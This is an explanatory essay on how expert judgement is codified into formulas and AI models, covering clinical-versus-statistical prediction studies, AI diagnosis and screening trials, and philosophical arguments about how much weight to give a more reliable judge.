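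Formulas also copy experts' mistakes. If all 29 psychologists had put too much weight on the same score, so would all 29 formulas. Goldberg's results fit the idea that copying helps by removing noise. He averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which cancelled out much of their noise, and the average had an accuracy of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average had an accuracy of 0.33, so copying no longer helped once most of the noise was gone.

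### Equal and random weights

If Goldberg's formulas worked because they captured how psychologists weigh evidence, the psychologists' weights should beat weights chosen at random. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports a test of this that he ran with Bernard Corrigan. They put all the cues on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. Then they picked the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the truth.

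| Task | Judges | Formulas copying judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
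| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

In the last task, which was artificial, people learned to guess a number that the experimenters had calculated from an ellipse's size, shape and shade of grey. The judges' own weights did clearly better than random ones only in this task, and equal weights beat the judges' weights in all five. The formulas therefore gained little from the judges' sense of how much each cue matters.

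Random weights do so well because different weights usually lead to similar predictions. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, their predictions still have a correlation of 0.8. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the predictions rises to 0.93. Whether each cue is added or subtracted matters much more. A formula that adds two unrelated cues has a correlation of zero with a formula that subtracts one from the other.

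Equal weights can beat regression, which calculates the weights that best fit past cases. This is the trade-off between bias and variance that Gigerenzer and Brighton used to defend simple rules. Dawes says that regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. The studies of students' grades had about 90 students and ten cues, or about nine students per cue, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per cue, and regression predicted much better.

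Dawes concludes that good prediction is mostly a matter of choosing the right cues and then adding them up. Experts are good at choosing cues, but the doctors in Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease could not combine them into a useful forecast. They examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded particular features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

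A hospital that wanted to codify those doctors' expertise would therefore do better to keep the list of features and discard the verdicts. The formula would still need the doctors to use a microscope and record the features for each new patient.

### Learning from experts' labels

Developers of medical AI often train neural networks on images that experts have labelled. This resembles what Goldberg did, but with far more flexible models and usually with labels from several experts. A network can learn combinations of features that a linear formula misses, so it can lose less of what the experts know. It can also find useful cues that nobody has listed. But it learns only from the answers the experts gave, which may be wrong.

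Suppose that experts label 80% of scans correctly and that their labels are the only source of answers. If their mistakes are random, a network trained on enough scans can average them out, as Goldberg's formulas did, and become more accurate than the experts. However, a test against the same experts' labels could not show this, because even a network that was right about every scan would match only 80% of the labels. If the experts all make the same mistake on the same kind of scan, the network will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct. At best, then, the network learns what the experts would say if they were consistent.

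In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed this problem at a large American hospital. Developers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth." For 11 months in 2019, the researchers followed radiologists with management duties who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had excellent published results but disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them.

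One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors manage growth disorders. Its developers had used the average reading of three children's radiologists as the correct answer. When a hospital tested the tool against the average reading of two of its own radiologists, the results often differed. The hospital's managers first wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard, since radiologists use several reference atlases and methods, but then realised they did not know how much their own radiologists' readings varied. One manager admitted to having "no idea" how good they were. No further test can settle a child's bone age, so the managers had nothing better than these readings to compare the tool with.

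Another tool drew outlines around brain tumours. One outline included half the scalp, which was obviously wrong even allowing for disagreement among experts. But the managers also argued about an outline their own expert had drawn, and found that they would have marked the tumour in quite different ways.

The labels also left out much of how radiologists work. They compare a new mammogram with the woman's earlier ones and would consider it malpractice not to. The radiologists who read mammograms for one tool's developers saw only the current image, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. Lebovitz and colleagues call the verdict on a scan "know-what" and the practices that lead to it "know-how", and argue that these tools captured only know-what.

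The researchers studied one hospital and did not report how accurate the tools were in its trials. Their evidence shows that a tool can score impressively even when its labels are doubtful, but not how often tools trained on labels fail. The managers still moved ahead with the bone and brain tools because existing methods were so uncertain, and with a tool that put urgent chest X-rays at the front of the queue because radiologists would continue to read every image.

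### Learning from outcomes

The hospital's other two tools looked for breast cancer, and their developers had mostly avoided the problem of disputed labels. They used biopsy results as the labels for both tools, except that for women in the ultrasound data who had not had a biopsy, they used a doctor's diagnosis a year later. In published tests, both tools were better than radiologists at ranking women with cancer above women without it.

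A model trained on outcomes can outperform the experts because it is not trained to agree with them. In Goldberg's study, a simple formula derived from patients' actual diagnoses had a correlation of 0.44 with those diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. The formula added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others.

In *Models*, Collins describes a formula that the economist Orley Ashenfelter devised for Bordeaux wines. It uses the summer temperature and the rainfall in winter and at harvest, and it predicted the price of mature vintages better than experts who had tasted the young wine. Ashenfelter needed some knowledge of wine to know that the weather matters, but the formula contains none of the tasters' skill, so it is harder to call a model like this codified expertise. The reason to trust it is its record of predicting prices, not the tasters'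 reputation.

Some outcomes also depend on expert opinion. A pathologist has to read a biopsy, and the diagnoses that Goldberg treated as the truth came from clinicians who had more information than his 29 psychologists. In these cases, the outcome is the judgment of better-informed experts, and a model trained on it can still inherit their mistakes.

Training on outcomes also loses whatever nobody recorded. A woman whose scan looks normal does not usually have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may go unrecorded, and nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a court date if released. Recorded outcomes may also measure something other than what people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. An expert may know from a textbook how to treat a disease that appears only twice in a hospital's records, but two cases are too few to train a model on. MYCIN could recognise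 rare infections because doctors had told its builders about them.

Testing these models can be hard for a hospital that lacks good records of outcomes. In its own trial of the two breast tools, the hospital used a single radiologist's reading as the correct answer for most cases. If a tool found a cancer that the radiologist missed, this would count as the tool's mistake. The managers could see that both the tools and the radiologists were sometimes wrong, but could not tell which were wrong more often, and they did not commit to either tool.

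### Large language models

Large language models get their abilities in several of these ways at once. Developers first train them to predict text, which includes textbooks, research papers and case reports, but also much written by people who know little about the subject. This gives a model access to what experts in thousands of fields have written down, without anyone interviewing them as MYCIN's builders did, but the text leaves out most of what experts cannot put into words.

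Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. This has the same weakness as training on experts' labels. If the raters cannot tell a correct diagnosis from one that only sounds convincing, the training will reward both. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with known solutions and programs that must pass tests. The skill of human experts doesn't limit how good a model can become through this training. Claude learned from a great deal of mathematicians' writing, but it can't have copied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it found with Alpöge in November 2026, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

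How much of a language model's answer is codified expertise therefore depends on the question. A model that gives the standard dose of a common drug is probably repeating what experts have written. Its skill at proving theorems comes much more from practice on problems whose answers can be checked. It is harder to train a model that way to advise on whether a frail patient should have an operation, because the result may take years to appear and nobody learns what would have happened under the other choice. So a model that outdoes mathematicians at proofs may not outdo surgeons at deciding when to operate.

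## What comparisons of models and experts have found

A hospital considering a diagnostic model might ask whether the model is more accurate than its doctors, whether the doctors would do better with the model than without it, and whether doctors using the model would do better than the model alone. The answers can differ, because a model that is more accurate than the doctors will not help them if they ignore it, and doctors who improve a great deal with a model's help can still make more mistakes than the model alone. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for almost a century, and the result is fairly clear for many kinds of prediction. Far fewer studies have tested experts and models working together.

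### Meehl's question

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 paroled prisoners. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable in the opinion of experts. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of this kind when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

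By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians with formulas, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked how someone should use a set of facts about a person. They can think the facts over and form an impression, which Meehl called the clinical method, or they can put the facts into a formula or table. The facts may come from any source, including a clinician's own observations. In every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians. Meehl had counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but a later check of its statistics showed a tie.

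In one study, university counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had each student's aptitude test score and school record, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

A 1941 study by Phyllis Wittman covered 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists discussed each patient at a conference and predicted how well the treatment would work. Wittman's scale made the same prediction by adding up 30 ratings, many of them impressions that the psychiatrists formed in their ordinary work. The scale predicted the correct outcome, out of five possible ones, for 81% of patients, while the psychiatrists did so for 45%. Grove and Meehl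 suspect that the psychiatrists' predictions influenced the staff who later rated the outcomes, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

When Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons, and the formulas equalled or beat the clinicians in almost all of them. According to the review, a fair test must give both sides the same information and try the formula on new cases, because a formula will look good on the cases used to build it.

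### A count of 136 studies

The largest review of this older research is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and four colleagues. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that had tested both human judgement and a mechanical method on a question about health or human behaviour. They counted as mechanical any method that always gives the same answer for the same facts, from a cut-off on a single test to an early AI program. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons.

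They left out studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, since one group might have been easier to predict. They also left out studies in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction and the formula could not, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases.

A review of 136 studies compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas, using the median difference within each study. In an early account of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for the more accurate side if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of cases right, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57, and as a tie if it was smaller. By this rule, the formulas won 64 studies, the clinicians won eight, and 64 were ties.

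In the 2000 paper, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%, depending on the scoring method. Even using the lowest figure for formulas and the highest for clinicians, formulas did clearly better twice as often as clinicians did.

Ties were common, however, so a formula will often fail to beat the experts on a new task. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. The saving is smaller with a formula like Wittman's, which needs psychiatrists' ratings.

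### Were the comparisons fair?

Neither experience nor training made much difference to how people did against the formulas. Many clinicians disliked these findings and suspected that the studies had used weak experts, but the people tested ranged from beginners to highly qualified medical specialists. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition may explain why experience helped so little, since many of the clinicians were predicting outcomes such as violence or the results of therapy, where feedback is slow and patchy. Grove's team scored each study by its median comparison, so an unusually good clinician could still have beaten a formula.

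Clinicians seldom predicted more accurately than a formula even when they had more information, which weakens their objection that a formula uses a handful of facts while they see the whole person. Grove's team excluded any study in which the formula had information that the clinicians lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, as the university counsellors did. In the 2000 paper, clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. An interview leaves a vivid impression, and clinicians may give it too much weight, as people do with Julie's early reading.

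Researchers may have picked targets that suit formulas, and the evidence only partly rules this out. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole violations, bankruptcies and success in training, among other things. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. However, every study needed an outcome that someone could record and a formula that applied to every case, so the results are a poor guide to one-off judgements, such as whether a foreign government is about to start a war.

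Many of these studies also did not test how well experts decide what to find out next, which is much of a doctor's skill. The psychologists in Goldberg's study, for example, could not ask for anything beyond the test scores.

### Diagnosing hard cases step by step

Microsoft researchers tested this skill in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Their system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual and confusing cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

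*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case began with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who had a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

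A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. At first it answered "not available" when someone ordered a test that the real patient had not had, but this revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it generate a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis.

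A second language model then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be much the same as under the true diagnosis. Physicians who graded 112 of the diagnoses disagreed with the model's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check for errors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 working alone suggested nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO took account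 of the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the published results for MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference material and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. The researchers also ran the test on records of American emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. The system was right 80% of the time on these records, and the doctors 47%.

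The 2025 version of the test did not let doctors look anything up, because the journal's cases are online and they might have found the answers. Its 21 British and American doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and got 20% of the cases right. Allowing references made the test fairer and helped the doctors, but most of the gap between them and the system remained. The doctors were still generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually send patients like these to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues concede that no single doctor could master such a range of cases. The result therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone on cases that such doctors rarely see through to a diagnosis, but it is still unknown whether the system would beat a good hospital.

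Most of the advantage seems to come from the language model rather than the five roles. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of cases right with a simple prompt and 81.9% when it played the panel. The panel also cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Even GPT-4o, an older model, got 49% right without the panel, compared with 41% for the best of the 21 doctors.

A model's training data might also have included some of the published cases. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on those. The training data of more recent models could include these cases too.

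None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the 2025 version could not measure false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 patients who complain of tiredness has a certain rare disease, and a system wrongly flags it in 5% of the others. The system would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case, but a test of only rare diseases would show none of them. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should give a better idea of how often false alarms occur.

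### Choosing a treatment

The MAI-DxO study compared a model with experts at diagnosis, but doctors also have to decide what to do about a disease. Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, argues in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) that doctors remain better at this. Diagnosis largely involves matching a patient to a known pattern, but two patients with the same disease may need different care. For example, blood thinners lower the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat but make any bleeding worse. A doctor might readily prescribe them to a healthy 70-year-old but hesitate to give them to a frail patient who keeps falling.

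*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports on an April study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points, from arrival to admission. They also tested it on decisions about care. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at both tasks. Parsons cites the study's diagnostic results, including 78% accuracy on hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

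Results about treatment are harder to interpret because nobody learns how a patient would have done on another drug. Researchers usually have to ask other doctors to rate a model's plan, as in the test of MYCIN, so a high score shows that the raters agree with the model. Only a trial that follows patients can show whether the model's plans help them live longer or feel better.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were good at reaching a final diagnosis but worse at drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain what is known so far. The list matters most early on, when doctors use it to decide which tests to order. A high score for final answers on complete case files may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do when a patient first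 walks in. MAI-DxO's running list of three diseases might make up for some of this weakness.

### Forecasting world events

Political forecasting was one of the fields in which Tetlock's experts did badly. His later tournaments identified a small group of people, known as superforecasters, who predict world events much better than most. These superforecasters are a harder test for a model than ordinary commentators.

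The Forecasting Research Institute compares human forecasters with language models on ForecastBench, a running set of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

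In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The human score was for the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. The superforecasters had answered an earlier batch of questions than the newest models, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. It projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so the 2025 ranking is a poor guide to whether superforecasters would still beat the best model today.

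### Experts with a model against experts without one

A comparison between a model and an expert cannot show what happens when the expert uses the model. The best evidence on that comes from breast screening. In the German study, radiologists chose for themselves when to use AI. A Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*

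In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas. In interim results, the AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
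|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours are new, and others were already present at the screening. If interval cancers are counted as misses, the sensitivity of screening with AI is 338 out of 420. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms than the other group.

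The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the 12% fall in interval cancers, which is small enough to be chance. In groups of almost the same size, screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial was designed to check that screening with AI did not lead to clearly more interval cancers than screening by two radiologists. It did not, and it required far less work from the radiologists.

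In the trial, the AI system both advised the radiologists and decided how many of them would read each scan. The results show that this arrangement works at least as well as ordinary double reading. Because the trial introduced both changes at once, it can't show how much the radiologists gained from the advice. It also can't show whether they improved on what the system would have done alone, since no group of women had their scans read only by AI.

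### Experts with a model against the model alone

Grove and Meehl write that clinicians often respond to the research on formulas by saying they use both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl think this compromise avoids the issue, because a parole board with a formula's prediction and a psychiatrist's impression still has to make one decision from them. An expert who sees the formula's prediction might still do better than the formula by following it most of the time and correcting its occasional mistakes.

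Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an early test of this by Leli and Filskov, in which clinicians diagnosed progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. The study answers all three of the hospital's questions.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 83% |
| Experienced clinicians alone | 58% |
| Experienced clinicians shown the formula's result | 75% |
| Inexperienced clinicians alone | 63% |
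| Inexperienced clinicians shown the formula's result | 68% |

The formula was more accurate than either group of clinicians, and both groups improved when they saw its result. But they would have done better still by copying it, so their departures from the formula must have been wrong more often than right. In a 2024 study that Parsons cites, ChatGPT alone likewise diagnosed complex cases better than doctors who were free to consult it.

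In both studies, the experts worked from the same written information as the model, so they had little to add except their own reading of it. A doctor at the bedside, or a judge with a defendant in court, may have information that the model lacks. To find out whether this information makes experts with a model better than the model alone, researchers have to check which was right when the expert and the model disagreed.

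## How much weight to give a better judge

Suppose a doctor disagrees with a model that has a better record. Without other information, the model is more likely to be right, but that does not settle how much the doctor's own opinion should still count. Philosophers give two main answers. On the preemption view, the judgement of an epistemic authority should replace a person's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the person should treat that judgement as strong evidence and combine it with everything else they know.

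Most of this debate concerns human authorities, but the main argument for preemption also applies to models because it depends only on which judge is right more often. Zagzebski (2014, *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*), the best-known defender of preemption, thinks that even a GPS navigator can be an authority.

### The track-record argument

The argument comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who was writing about political authority. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do on a certain kind of question. They could make up their own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight whenever the two answers differ. When this changes their mind, they will be wrong only as often as the authority, but when they keep their own answer, they will be wrong more often. To match the authority's record, they have to follow it every time.

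Suppose a model and a doctor each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which either answer is equally likely. The model is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 630 cases, only the model in 270, only the doctor in 70, and neither in 30. If the doctor always follows the model, 900 answers will be right. If the doctor overrules it in half of their 340 disagreements, chosen at random, only 800 will be right.

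Zagzebski also cites experiments, described in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018), in which rats did better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the actual flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

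Lackey replies that a person can follow an authority every time without setting their own reasons aside. If they treat its word as evidence that always outweighs the rest, their record will be just as good. The track-record argument therefore counts against giving one's own opinion too much weight, but it does not show that one should give it no weight at all.

Preemption may still be the better policy for people who weigh evidence badly. Lackey considers someone who knows they are poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. If they weigh the colleague's opinion against their own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may also distort the weighing, so they would probably do better to take the colleague's word.

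### What a disagreement does to confidence

In the example, the probability that only the model is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that only the doctor is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When they disagree, the odds are therefore 27 to 7 in the model's favour, so the model is right about 79% of the time. The probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. When they agree, the odds are therefore 21 to 1 in favour of their shared answer, which is right about 95% of the time.

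Someone who follows the preemption view will be 90% confident in the model's answer in both situations. Someone who follows the total evidence view will be 79% confident in one and 95% in the other. Both choose the model's answer every time, so they get the same number of cases right. But the second person's probabilities are more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.090.

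The difference matters when an action is worth taking only above a certain probability. Suppose a disease is treated with a dangerous operation, and operating on a healthy patient is six times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. Surgeons should operate only if the probability of disease is above 6/7, or about 86%. In 170 of the 340 disagreements, the model finds the disease and the doctor does not. Of these 170 patients, 135 are sick and 35 are healthy. If leaving one sick patient untreated counts as one unit of harm, operating on all of them does 35 × 6 = 210 units, while operating on none does 135. A surgeon who is 90% confident because the model is right 90% of the time will operate on them all and do more harm than good.

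All this assumes that the doctor's errors and the model's are independent. If both judge from the same image, a case that misleads one may well mislead the other. The columns of the table differ only in how much the two sets of errors overlap. In each column, the model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and the doctor in 700.

| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Some overlap | Doctor never right alone |
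|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 675 | 700 |
| Only the model right | 270 | 225 | 200 |
| Only the doctor right | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| Model right when they agree | 95% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Model right when they disagree | 79% | 90% | 100% |

In the middle column, the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the doctor agrees, so preemption gives exactly the right confidence. In the last column, a disagreement should make everyone more confident in the model. Two accuracy figures are therefore not enough to work out how much the doctor's opinion is worth without a count of who was right when the two disagreed.

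A doctor who does not have to act yet can also suspend judgement. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected to Zagzebski that this option breaks the analogy with Raz's examples, such as deciding whether to sell shares, where a person must do one thing or the other. If the doctor's and the model's errors are independent, a doctor who suspends judgement in every disagreement ends up with 630 true beliefs and 30 false ones. Following the model in those cases would add 270 true beliefs and 70 false ones, so suspending judgement is better for anyone who thinks a false belief is more than about four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski accepts that the answer depends on how much someone values having true beliefs over avoiding false ones, but points out that an authority can suspend judgement too. A model that reports "uncertain" on hard cases may already be giving up some true answers to avoid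 false ones.

### Objections to replacing one's own reasons

A common objection to preemption is that it requires people to believe anything an authority tells them. Zagzebski discusses a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. *Preemptive Authority* gives a similar example of trusted experts forecasting a rain of millstones. Zagzebski replies that the patient may stop regarding the physician as an authority, because the patient trusts their own belief that so many pills are harmful more than their judgement that the physician is a good guide. Lackey answers that the patient is then weighing the physician's word against other evidence, as the total evidence view recommends.

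On the total evidence view, an outrageous claim needs no special treatment. The example of the doctor and the model started from even odds, but some claims start from much lower odds. If a source that is right 99% of the time makes a claim that had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the odds that the claim is true become about 99 to 1,000,000, or roughly one in 10,000.

The philosopher Bokros, whose 2021 work on deference Lange recommends, offers preemptionists a better defence. A patient who defers to a physician about a treatment sets their own reasons aside only on that question, and can still use them to judge whether the physician deserves deference. The patient can consistently either accept the advice or stop treating the physician as an authority. They should stop if it is more likely that they misjudged the physician than that the advice is right. This answers the objection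 but concedes much of Lackey's point, because it reduces preemption to a default for ordinary cases, in which nothing about the claim casts doubt on its source.

Lackey's next objection is that preemption can trap people in a bad community. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are better guides to the truth than they are themselves, since the group taught them how to reflect. If they then set their other reasons aside, evidence from outside cannot change their mind. Zagzebski holds that a community has a duty to listen to outside criticism and to its own dissenters, but communities like the one in Lackey's example are the least likely to do so. The total evidence view helps only somewhat. It lets a new fact count for something, but a member who weighs all their evidence will still reach bad conclusions if nearly all of it comes from the group.

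Authorities can also exploit the people who trust them. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* presents this danger as a new problem for preemption. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption that allows people to disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger argues that preemption is especially implausible when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons, because they would have to set aside their own good reasons and believe only because the authority does. With the figures above, agreement should also raise confidence from 90% to 95% if the errors are independent, but someone who ignores their own opinion misses this increase.

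Katherine Dormandy has also criticised preemption for cutting people off from their own grounds for belief. Lackey adds that this loss becomes serious if the authority later proves untrustworthy, because a person who has relied on it for years may have gathered no other evidence.

People who pass an authority's judgement on to others need grounds as well. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who was away when a patient's scans arrived. A competent colleague tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and she tells the patient. The diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer any questions about it. Lackey concludes that experts should act as advisers who can explain their judgements, as expert witnesses do for a jury. A doctor who repeats a model's diagnosis without knowing its basis is in Matilda's position, but may have no colleague to ask.

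### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange argues that these objections are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know its strong record may assume that it already accounts for whatever they know, and so defer even when it does not. AI systems can also control what people read and see, which makes a bad source harder to escape. They do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn someone of a mistake. Finally, when a system gives only an answer, users who defer to it give up their own reasons without getting any others.

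Lange offers arguments rather than experiments, and they apply to some systems better than others. Software that selects someone's news could well trap them among bad sources, but a mammography system is less likely to do so because biopsies reveal some of its mistakes. A model can also give a probability, and if it is well calibrated, a figure of 60% is a more useful warning than a doctor's facial expression. The worry about missing reasons applies most clearly to systems that produce only a score.

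Lange concludes that people should defer to a reliable AI system by default, but should withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four grounds applies. The examples here are from breast screening.

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. A clinic might use software tested on mammograms to read ultrasound images.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors, for example if the system keeps flagging the same harmless kind of scar.
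- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. If two sources are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a disagreement leaves the odds even.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider, such as an earlier mammogram when the software sees only the current one.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but the default is close to preemption. The 70% doctor is not comparably reliable, so if the doctor also has no new evidence, none of the four grounds applies and the doctor should defer. Lange does not specify how confident the doctor should then be, although the surgeon's decision depended on that. The grounds also give users a reason to pause, but don't show how much to change their judgment. When users have new evidence, Lange suggests either giving it to the system and asking for a new answer or weighing it against the system's original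 answer.

One advantage of the four grounds is that doctors must stay skilled enough to recognise them. Lange hopes this will slow the loss of expertise that comes with always accepting a machine's answer, but it will only if doctors really look for the grounds each time.

### When one judge is unusually sure

A doctor who is right 70% of the time overall is more reliable on some cases than on others. Suppose the doctor feels sure in 200 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 95% of those, but in only about 64% of the rest. If the model is still right in 90% of the 200 cases and the errors are independent, then when the two disagree on one of those cases, the odds are 19 to 9 (about 68%) that the doctor is right, even though the model is much more accurate overall.

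The model's confidence can vary too. If it gives its answer a well-calibrated probability of only 60%, the odds rise to 19 to 1.5 in the doctor's favour, and the doctor is right about 93% of the time. If it gives 99%, the odds are 99 to 19 in the model's favour, and the model is right about 84% of the time.

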